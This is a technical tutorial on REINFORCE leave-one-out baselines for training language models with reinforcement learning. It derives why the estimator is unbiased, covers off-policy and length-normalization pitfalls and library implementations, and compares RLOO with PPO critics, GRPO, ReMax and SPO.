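# REINFORCE leave-one-out baselines for language models, and how they compare with PPO critics

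## Training a language model when only the finished answer is scored

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text, to improve its mathematics, code or conversation.

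The model usually gets one score, when the answer is finished, and that score is hard to interpret alone. A correct answer to a question the model always gets right is no reason to change the model, but a correct answer to one it nearly always gets wrong is a strong reason to make that answer more likely. Training therefore compares each score with the score the model usually gets on that question. RLOO estimates that usual score by averaging the scores of the model's other answers to the same question, while PPO trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict it.

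### Prompts, responses and rewards

This section borrows an arithmetic problem from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The question is the prompt, and everything the model writes after it is the response. A good response lists the eight primes, adds them and gives a final answer of 77.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The word "learning" could be one token, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that a split into "learn" and "-ing" is more common. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

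$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the reinforcement learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Responses are sampled at random, so the same prompt produces different ones. One reaches 77, another includes 1 as a prime and reaches 78, and a third omits 2 and reaches 75.

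For a problem like this, the reward comes from a checker, a short program that extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Programming tasks work the same way, with unit tests in place of the known answer. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards. The reward here is also sparse, meaning that the model gets a single number at the end of the response and nothing before it. The checker tests only the final answer, so a response that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel still gets a reward of 1.

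Many requests have no right answer to check, such as Zeng and colleagues' example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. For such prompts, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which of the two is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a network that outputs a score $r$ for any prompt and response, fitted so that the probability that people prefer response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The score can be any real number, but it too is given only once per response. When training on human preferences, developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and many recent runs with verifiable rewards omit that penalty, according to Lambert. Below, $R$ is the single number that a response finally receives.

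### Each token as an action, or the whole response

Text generation can be described in terms of reinforcement learning's states, actions and rewards in two ways. In the token view, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A 500-token response is then a sequence of 500 actions, and only the last one receives a reward. In the whole-response view, the prompt is the only state, and the complete response is one action with one reward.

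In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue for the whole-response view because partial responses have no true reward of their own and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, since the next state is the old one with a token added. This is clearly true of the primes problem. The argument fits less well when the model can run a program or search the web in the middle of a response, because its later choices then depend on text it did not write. Lambert describes such steps as genuinely distinct sequential decisions.

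The token view makes it possible to judge tokens separately. Suppose a response lists the eight primes correctly but then adds them incorrectly. A method that works token by token could, in principle, discourage the error without discouraging the correct list. The difficulty of working out which actions caused a delayed reward is called the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) presents this problem as the main reason to estimate how well things are going before the reward arrives.

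### The REINFORCE gradient

Training tries to maximize the expected reward over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

With a 0/1 checker and a single prompt, this is just the success rate $p$. To raise it, the training software needs the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$, that is, the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases $J$ fastest. It cannot get this by differentiating the checker, which is an ordinary program that compares two strings. The way around the obstacle is to differentiate the probabilities instead. For one prompt:

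$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first equality holds because the checker's score for a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so only the response's probability changes. The second uses the chain rule, by which $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The right-hand side is now an average over the policy's own responses:

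$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

We can estimate an average like this by sampling. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the score of a sampled response multiplied by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This gradient, called the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely.

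Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score function. With $n$ prompts per update, $k$ responses per prompt and $N=nk$ responses in all, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})$$

The same $R_i$ multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in response $i$. If a response includes three unnecessary lines on whether 9 is prime but still reaches the correct answer, 77, the update makes those lines more likely too. When the only reward comes at the end, treating each token as an action gives the same formula as treating the whole response as one action. The inner sum excludes text inserted by a tool, because its probability does not depend on $\theta$.

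### Why the raw estimate is noisy

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the trouble. Let the success rate on the primes problem be $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and suppose it currently stands at one in four. The true gradient is $p(1-p)=0.1875$. The score function is $1-p=0.75$ for a correct response and $-p=-0.25$ for a wrong one. A single response therefore gives an estimate of $1\times0.75=0.75$ if it is correct and $0\times(-0.25)=0$ if it is wrong. These average out to 0.1875, as they should, but no single response gives anything close to it. Averaging four responses helps only somewhat:

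| Correct responses out of 4 | Probability | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.375 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.75 |

Nearly a third of these updates leave the model unchanged, and about a quarter are at least twice as large as they should be. Wrong responses contribute nothing to the updates, even though they also provide evidence.

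Real responses run to thousands of tokens, and length can make the noise worse. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) bound the variance of a gradient estimate from one response when rewards are between 0 and 1. If each token's gradient has an expected squared size of at most $C$, the variance is at most $C$ times the number of tokens. This bound allows the variance to grow with length but doesn't prove that it does. In simulated control tasks, however, they measured more noise relative to the gradient's size when episodes were longer.

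Two kinds of error need separate names here. Variance is the random spread of the estimate from one batch of samples to the next. Bias is the gap that remains between the average of the estimates and the true gradient, however many samples go into that average. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a batch estimate as

$$\text{squared bias}+\frac{\text{variance per response}}{N}$$

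A larger batch reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but not its bias. The raw REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, so its only problem is variance, which sampling more responses can reduce, though this takes more compute. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. Whether to accept some bias in exchange for lower variance therefore depends on how many responses the compute budget allows.

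### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy for the noise is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward before multiplying:

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The reward minus the baseline, $R-b$, is the simplest estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

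In *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Ma gives an extreme example with two equally likely outcomes, whose rewards are 1001 and 998 and whose score functions are $z$ and $-z$. The raw estimates are $1001z$ and $-998z$, which point in opposite directions and average $1.5z$. Subtracting a baseline of 1000 from each reward changes the estimates to $z$ and $2z$. Their average is still $1.5z$, but both now point in the direction of that average.

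The same thing happens on the primes problem with a baseline of 0.25, the policy's current success rate. A correct response now contributes $0.75\times0.75=0.5625$, and a wrong one, which contributed nothing before, contributes $(-0.25)\times(-0.25)=0.0625$. The average remains 0.1875, while the standard deviation for a single response falls from 0.32 to 0.22. The next section proves that the average is unchanged by any baseline that does not depend on the response being scored.

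Expected reward is the natural baseline, though not always the best one. Ma calls it near optimal, but in this one-parameter model it reduces the noise only when $p$ is below two thirds and adds noise above that.

The value function $V$ extends the idea to unfinished responses. It is the expected final reward for a given prompt and partial response if the current policy writes the rest. Before the first token of the primes problem, $V$ equals $p$, which is 0.25. After a correct list of all eight primes, $V$ might be 0.9. After a list that includes 9, it might drop close to zero, unless the policy often catches its own mistakes. The exact values are unknown and have to be estimated.

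### Sibling responses or a trained critic

RLOO samples a group of $k$ responses to the same prompt and gives each response a baseline equal to the mean reward of the other $k-1$. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each wrong one has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. All the tokens of a response share its advantage. RLOO needs no extra network, but it does need several responses per prompt, and with a small group the baseline is only a rough estimate of the expected reward.

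PPO usually uses a critic, a network that predicts the final reward at every token from the prompt and the response so far. A critic is easy to confuse with a reward model. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a reward model stays fixed during this stage of training, whereas a critic estimates the reward that the current policy would earn on average from a partial response, so PPO has to retrain the critic after each batch as the policy changes. The simplest form of this retraining minimizes the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the rewards the responses earned.

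The leave-one-out baseline and the PPO critic estimate the same quantity at the start of a response. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) notes that the expected value of the leave-one-out baseline is exactly $V$ for the prompt. The critic keeps making estimates throughout the response, so different tokens can receive different advantages, and it works even with one response per prompt. However, it is another network to train, typically a language model itself, and its predictions may be poor.

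If PPO only subtracts the critic's predictions from the observed reward, poor predictions add noise to the gradient but don't bias it, as Venkatraman and colleagues note. But PPO commonly also replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping, and then the critic's errors can bias the gradient. A setting called λ controls how much of the reward is replaced.

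PPO also limits the size of each update, which is called clipping. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the probability when the response was sampled. Once this ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1, often 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping lets PPO take several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. Without a limit, these steps can change the policy so much that training collapses.

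Clipping made a large difference in the setting it was designed for. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with a 20% clipping margin and −0.39 without clipping. Clipping seems to matter much less for a language model that already writes well. In preference training, Ahmadian and colleagues found that it took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it did no harm. Clipping also doesn't require a critic and can be combined with leave-one-out advantages. An experiment that compares plain RLOO with standard PPO therefore changes both the baseline and the update rule, so a difference in the results may not come from the critic.

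## The leave-one-out estimator and why it is unbiased

A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it is independent of the response whose reward it adjusts, even if it is a poor estimate of the expected reward. The proof uses one property of the score function $z(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

### Why a baseline drops out of the average

For a fixed prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, and they still add up to 1 after any change to the parameters. The average score function is therefore zero:

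$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[z(y)]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

In the one-parameter model of the primes problem, where the score function is 0.75 or −0.25, the average is $0.25\times0.75-0.75\times0.25=0$.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the expected gradient by $-\mathbb{E}[b\,z(y)]$. If $b$ is independent of $y$ given the prompt, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

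$$\mathbb{E}[b\,z(y)\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\;\mathbb{E}[z(y)\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\times 0=0$$

The estimator is unbiased even if $b$ is inaccurate. A constant of 1000 keeps it unbiased, and so does a critic's prediction from the prompt alone. The words "given the prompt" matter because the baseline and the response may both depend on the prompt, and a useful baseline should be lower on hard prompts.

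For example, a baseline equal to the response's own reward fails because the advantage is always zero and the policy never learns.

### The formula and the algorithm

RLOO samples $k$ responses to the same prompt, independently, from the current policy. The baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the other $k-1$:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Each $R_j$ in that sum depends on $y_j$, and once the prompt is known, $y_j$ carries no information about $y_i$. The baseline therefore meets the condition, and the estimate for one prompt is unbiased:

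$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\,z(y_i)$$

The $k$ terms are not independent, because each reward also appears in the baselines of the other samples. This dependence affects the variance of their sum but not its expectation.

One update goes as follows.

1. Draw $n$ prompts from the training set.
2. Sample $k\ge2$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
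3. Compute the reward $R_i$ of every response.
4. Within each group, add up the $k$ rewards. For response $i$, subtract $R_i$ from the total and divide by $k-1$ to get $b_i$.
5. Set the advantage to $A_i=R_i-b_i$ and treat it as a fixed number, so that no gradient flows through it.
6. Multiply each $A_i$ by the summed log-probability of the response's tokens, average over all $N=nk$ responses, and take one gradient step to increase the result.
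7. Throw the responses away and start again with the updated policy.

Steps 4 and 5 take only a few lines of code, but Lambert warns in *Lecture 4* that the data loader has to keep the responses to each prompt together. If it mixes responses to different prompts, the baselines come from other prompts' rewards. The gradient would still be unbiased by the proof above, but it would be noisier, so training would probably still work to some extent and the bug could go unnoticed.

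### Four responses, worked through

For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 from the previous section, the algorithm gives advantages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

More generally, let $s$ of the $k$ responses succeed. A successful response has $s-1$ successes among its $k-1$ siblings, and a failed one has $s$:

$$A_{\text{success}}=1-\frac{s-1}{k-1}=\frac{k-s}{k-1},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\frac{s}{k-1}$$

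The advantages in a group add up to zero. Whatever the group size, a lone success gets an advantage of 1 and a lone failure gets −1. With three successes out of four, each success gets 1/3. If all the responses succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero.

In the one-parameter model, the whole estimate simplifies to $s(k-s)/(k(k-1))$, so it is easy to check against the true gradient of 0.1875. The last column of the table uses the mean of all four rewards, including the response's own, as the baseline.

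| Correct responses out of 4 | Probability | Leave-one-out estimate | Estimate with the full group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | 0.1406 |

No row of the leave-one-out column equals 0.1875, but the average does.

### What goes wrong when a response counts towards its own baseline

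The full group mean $\bar R$ contains $R_i/k$, so it is not independent of $y_i$. Since $b_i=(k\bar R-R_i)/(k-1)$, a little algebra gives

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{k-1}{k}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, and so does the expected gradient, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also states. The factor is 1/2 for two responses, 3/4 for four and 15/16 for sixteen. This bias is mild because the expected gradient still points in the right direction, and if all prompts have the same $k$, multiplying the learning rate by $k/(k-1)$ restores the original step.

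Because $z$ averages zero, the true gradient for a prompt is the covariance between the reward and the score function. RLOO is the standard unbiased estimate of that covariance from $k$ samples, which divides by $k-1$. Subtracting the full mean amounts to dividing by $k$ instead, which accounts for the factor. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a related form, writing the leave-one-out gradient as an average over pairs of responses. Each pair's contribution is proportional to the difference between its two rewards, so a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing.

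### Where the estimator came from

Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm already allowed for a baseline. Later work computed that baseline from other samples of the same input. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces RLOO to papers by Salimans and Knowles in 2014, Kool and colleagues in 2019, and Richter and colleagues in 2020. An earlier related method is VIMCO, which Mnih and Rezende published in 2016 for training models with hidden discrete variables. Its objective takes the logarithm of an average over several samples, and it computes a baseline for each sample from the others.

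For the leave-one-out estimator, work on language models usually cites *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, a short workshop paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019). They trained a network to solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once. The network took 20 locations as input and produced a tour one location at a time, much as a language model produces tokens. Training minimized the expected length of the tour.

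The experiment compared four estimators. Two sampled a single tour per problem and took a baseline either from the rest of the batch or from the tour the network produced by always choosing its most likely next step. The other two sampled several tours per problem, one with repeats and one without, and used the tours as baselines for one another. Kool and colleagues found that sampling several tours per problem gave the same performance with less data, and that forbidding repeats improved performance further. "Data" here means problems, each with several tours, so the saving in problems is larger than any saving in sampling. But the extra tours took fairly little computation, because the part of the network that reads the problem had to run only once per problem.

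Ahmadian and colleagues took the estimator from this paper into preference training in 2024.

### Responses that are not independent

The proof doesn't cover sampling without repeats, because knowing $y_j$ then rules out one possibility for $y_i$. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose the primes problem had only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and the software sampled two without repeats. It would always get one of each, with advantages of 1 and −1. The plain RLOO estimate would then be 0.5 whatever the success rate, while the true gradient is 0.1875.

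*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) derives a corrected, unbiased estimator for sampling without replacement. It reweights each sample to account for its changed probability of selection, and separately reweights the other samples in the baseline. Ordinary language model sampling allows repeats, so it doesn't need this correction, but a pipeline that filters out duplicate responses is in effect sampling without replacement.

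Siblings can share some randomness without biasing the estimator. In *Cord* (2026), which trains a decoding rule for language models that fill in masked tokens, all the siblings for a prompt share part of their randomness. Its proof conditions on the shared part. The remaining choices are then independent and the score function still averages zero, so the baseline still drops out. The same reasoning covers a programming task where the checker generates random unit tests once and runs all $k$ responses on them. It doesn't cover a judge that ranks the $k$ responses against each other, because $y_i$ then affects its siblings' rewards.

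Some methods run one response part of the way and then branch it into several continuations, because agents that use tools take a long time to run. Given the shared prefix, the continuations are independent, so the mean reward of the siblings is a valid baseline for the tokens after the branch. It isn't valid for the tokens before the branch, because every sibling's reward depends on them. Those tokens have the same score function in all $k$ responses, and the $k$ advantages sum to zero, so their total gradient is exactly zero, however good or bad the prefix was.

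*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) deals with this by masking the shared prefix out of the loss for the branched responses. It also samples complete responses to the same prompt, which train the early tokens in the usual way. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) instead passes the sibling comparison back to the prefix, with a discount. This seems doubtful as a way to judge the prefix, because the difference between one continuation and its siblings averages zero for any prefix, good or bad. On average, the signal passed back therefore doesn't reflect whether the prefix helped.

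A cleaner solution is to take the baseline from separate trees. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves, so each attempt at a prompt produces a tree of responses. The baseline for every response in a tree, including the sub-agents' responses, is the mean final reward of the other trees for that prompt. Because the trees are independent, this baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate for any response. It may poorly reflect how hard a particular subtask was, but that only adds noise.

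### Responses from an older model

Large training runs often generate responses and update the model asynchronously on separate sets of machines, so the responses come from an older policy $\mu$ than the one being updated. Responses to the same prompt usually remain independent, even when different versions of the model generate them. But the other half of the proof fails, because the new policy's score function averages zero only over responses from the new policy.

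If the model's current success rate on the primes problem is 0.25 but the responses come from an older version with a success rate of 0.20, the average score function is $0.20\times0.75-0.80\times0.25=-0.05$. Because this average is not zero, any nonzero baseline shifts the expected gradient.

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. Here the ratios are 1.25 for a correct response and 0.9375 for a wrong one, and the average score function returns to zero. Leave-one-out is unbiased again if the ratios are exact and each is computed from the version that produced the response. It stays unbiased even though the siblings' rewards now reflect the older policy's success rate, because the proof doesn't require an accurate baseline. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that the ratios change which baseline gives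 the least variance, so a plain mean may reduce the noise less than before.

Exact ratios are rarely practical for long responses. The ratio for a response is a product over its tokens, and if each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the product would be about 21,000. Systems therefore cap the ratios, usually token by token. *LlamaRL* (2025), which presents a training system whose sampler may lag by one update, notes that a higher cap reduces bias but increases variance.

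The right ratio is sometimes unavailable. The asynchronous training system AReaL can pool responses whose segments come from different policy versions, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026). Each segment then needs the probabilities from its own version, but *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the version needed for a clean correction may be missing.

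Even without any delay, sampling and training software can give the same tokens slightly different probabilities under the same model. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, attributes this to differences in low-level code and sometimes in numerical precision. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the full ratio into a part due to this numerical discrepancy and a part due to the policy's age. Separating these parts requires the training software's probabilities under the old parameters. OpenRLHF's optional correction keeps each token's ratio between 0.5 and 5 by default, which again introduces some bias.

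Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Excluding unlikely tokens is a common way to improve text quality, but the sampler then draws from a different distribution than the policy. Importance ratios can't fully correct this because the sampler never produces some responses the policy could give.

### Reusing a batch, and dividing by length

The algorithm above takes one gradient step per batch. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so many runs take several steps on each batch, using PPO's probability ratios and clipping. On the first step, the ratios are all 1 and the gradient is exactly RLOO's. Lambert notes that even in a single pass, the ratios don't all stay at 1 if the software splits the batch into minibatches, because the policy has already changed by the time the software reaches the second one.

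For that second piece, exact whole-response ratios would keep the estimate unbiased, because the earlier step used other prompts. Clipping would bias the estimate, since clipping removes some contributions according to how far the policy has moved. A second pass over the same responses breaks the guarantee of unbiasedness even without clipping, because the parameters now depend on those responses and the proof assumes fresh samples.

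Dividing each response's gradient by its length $T$ looks like harmless bookkeeping, but $T$ is a property of the response. The baseline's contribution becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[b\,\frac{z(y)}{T}\Big]=\mathbb{E}[b]\;\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\Big]$$

This is generally not zero, because changing the policy changes how long its responses are. Each token of a correct 100-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in an equally good 1,000-token response, and wrong responses get a weaker penalty per token the longer they are. The update therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum length, does not have this effect. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a separate change, covered in the next section.

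### Where the KL penalty enters

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, or KL penalty, raises a small puzzle. RLOO normally subtracts it from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the original score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation of REINFORCE assumed that the reward for a given response does not depend on $\theta$, but the penalized reward does. Differentiating it adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[z(y)]$ to the gradient, which is zero by the identity at the start of this section. RLOO can therefore treat the penalized reward as a constant when differentiating. Each sibling's penalty also enters the baseline, but this adds no bias because the penalty depends only on that sibling.

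GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it. OpenRLHF's guide warns that the simple log-ratio is not valid as a loss term, and the same identity explains why. The gradient of the log-ratio is the score function, which averages to zero, so on average the penalty would not keep the policy close to the reference model.

### What libraries ship under the name RLOO

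Two experiments that both report "RLOO" may have run different estimators, because libraries attach the leave-one-out advantage to different update rules.

Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* is closest to the original with its default settings. It uses each batch for one step, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward with $\beta=0.05$, and does not normalize the advantages. The default group size is 2, so each response's baseline is the reward of the other response to the same prompt. If the user turns on batch reuse, the trainer clips the ratio of the *whole response* at 20%. A 1,000-token response reaches that limit if every token's probability rises by about 0.02%, so this is much more restrictive than clipping each token's ratio at 20%. An older version of the trainer also treated the whole response as one action, and implemented RLOO as PPO with one pass over an unsplit batch.

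Other libraries put the leave-one-out advantage into PPO's token-by-token loss. OpenRLHF describes its RLOO as a leave-one-out baseline with PPO clipping and a per-token KL penalty, which users can move from the reward to the loss. Dong's AReaL documentation page, *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, gives an objective that clips token ratios and divides by each response's length, so it has the length bias described above. The general PPO-style objective for asynchronous training in *COPC* (2026) also divides by response length.

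SWIFT's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* describes how to run RLOO by changing two settings on the library's GRPO trainer. One selects the leave-one-out advantage, and the other moves the KL penalty into the reward. The other options are the same as for GRPO. When rLLM runs on the Tinker training service, it defaults to an importance-sampling loss for RLOO and the PPO loss for GRPO.

Another open-source library, verl, subtracts the full group mean from the reward and multiplies the result by $k/(k-1)$, which gives the leave-one-out advantage. Its standard loss clips token ratios and averages over all the tokens in the batch. Users can instead sum over each response's tokens, as in the formula above, or divide by each response's length. The library has two versions of the RLOO function, which differ when a prompt has only one response. One uses the raw reward as the advantage, and the other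 sets the advantage to zero.

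## How leave-one-out differs from other baselines built from sampled rewards

Leave-one-out is one of several ways to build a baseline from sampled rewards, without a critic. The alternatives average different sets of rewards, and some also rescale the result. Many experiments that bear on RLOO tested one of these alternatives instead, so how far their results apply to RLOO depends on how similar the two methods are. The four rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 are again the example.

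### Six methods applied to one group

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

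Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops this division and corrects the length bias described in the previous section. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, which is 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. Both values are RLOO's advantages multiplied by three quarters, the factor $(k-1)/k$ from the previous section.

Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels this factor because it scales each update by the recent size of the gradient. The factor matters more if the loss contains a separate KL penalty, because it shrinks the reward term but not the penalty. With two responses per prompt, the same penalty coefficient restrains the policy twice as strongly under Dr. GRPO as under RLOO.

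REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of all $N$ rewards in the batch from each reward, then divides the result by their standard deviation. If half the responses in the batch are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, −1, −1 and −1.

ReMax generates one extra response to each prompt by always choosing the most likely next token, and uses the reward of this greedy response as the baseline. The four advantages are 1, 0, 0 and 0 if the greedy response is wrong, and 0, −1, −1 and −1 if it is right. Because the greedy response involves no random draw, the baseline is independent of the sampled responses and the gradient stays unbiased.

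In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) sample one response per prompt instead of a group. Their method, SPO, stores a count of successes $\alpha$ and a count of failures $\beta$ for each prompt, and uses the estimated success rate $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ as the baseline. After each new response, SPO multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor and adds the new result to one of them. This factor is smaller when the policy has changed more since it last answered the prompt. The baseline uses the counts from before the current response, which keeps the gradient unbiased.

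Suppose the counts are 2 and 6, the forgetting factor is 0.875, and the four rewards arrive on four successive visits. The first advantage is 0.75. The success raises the estimate to 0.34, and the next three advantages are −0.34, −0.30 and −0.26. SPO then normalizes advantages across the batch, which the table doesn't show.

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Correct response | Wrong responses |
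|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | mean of the other three | nothing | 1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean, 0.25 | nothing | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | group mean, 0.25 | group standard deviation, 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| REINFORCE++ | batch mean, 0.5 | batch standard deviation, 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| ReMax, greedy response wrong | 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy response right | 1 | nothing | 0 | −1 |
| SPO | running estimate, 0.25 at first | (batch normalization left out) | 0.75 | −0.34, −0.30, −0.26 |

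With 0/1 rewards, ReMax's baseline is always 0 or 1 because it is the reward of the greedy response. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, this baseline has a squared error of 0.25 as an estimate of the expected reward, compared with an average of 0.083 for the leave-one-out mean of three other samples. ReMax's baseline can be more accurate on very easy and very hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the greedy response fails, the squared error is 0.0025 for ReMax and averages 0.016 for leave-one-out.

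SPO can use each response without waiting for others to the same prompt. In a simulation of agent tasks whose running times vary widely, Xu and Ding estimated that this made training up to 4.35 times faster. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. SPO scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO on five benchmarks when answers were chosen by majority vote over 32 responses. The running estimate may not explain all of this gain, because SPO also samples prompts with uncertain outcomes more often.

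### What GRPO's division optimizes

Dividing by the standard deviation looks like a change of scale, but each prompt has its own standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward it approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows, so the expected gradient for one prompt becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that GRPO approximately maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving a prompt, whereas plain REINFORCE maximizes the average of $p$. RLOO also maximizes the average of $p$, because an unbiased baseline doesn't change the objective. Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt. Under RLOO, a gain of one percentage point raises the objective by the same amount on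 any prompt. Under GRPO with a large group, going from 1% to 2% raises the objective about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

Real groups are small, and this changes the picture considerably. Davis and Recht also derive the exact weight for any group size. With the weight at $p=0.5$ set to 1, their formula gives these values:

| Success rate | RLOO, any $k$ | GRPO, $k=4$ | GRPO, $k=16$ | GRPO, very large $k$ |
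|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.93 | 5.03 |

With four responses, the reweighting almost vanishes, because a prompt that the policy rarely solves usually produces four failures and no gradient. With two or three responses, it vanishes completely, because every group that contains both outcomes has the same standard deviation. GRPO's advantages are then RLOO's times a constant.

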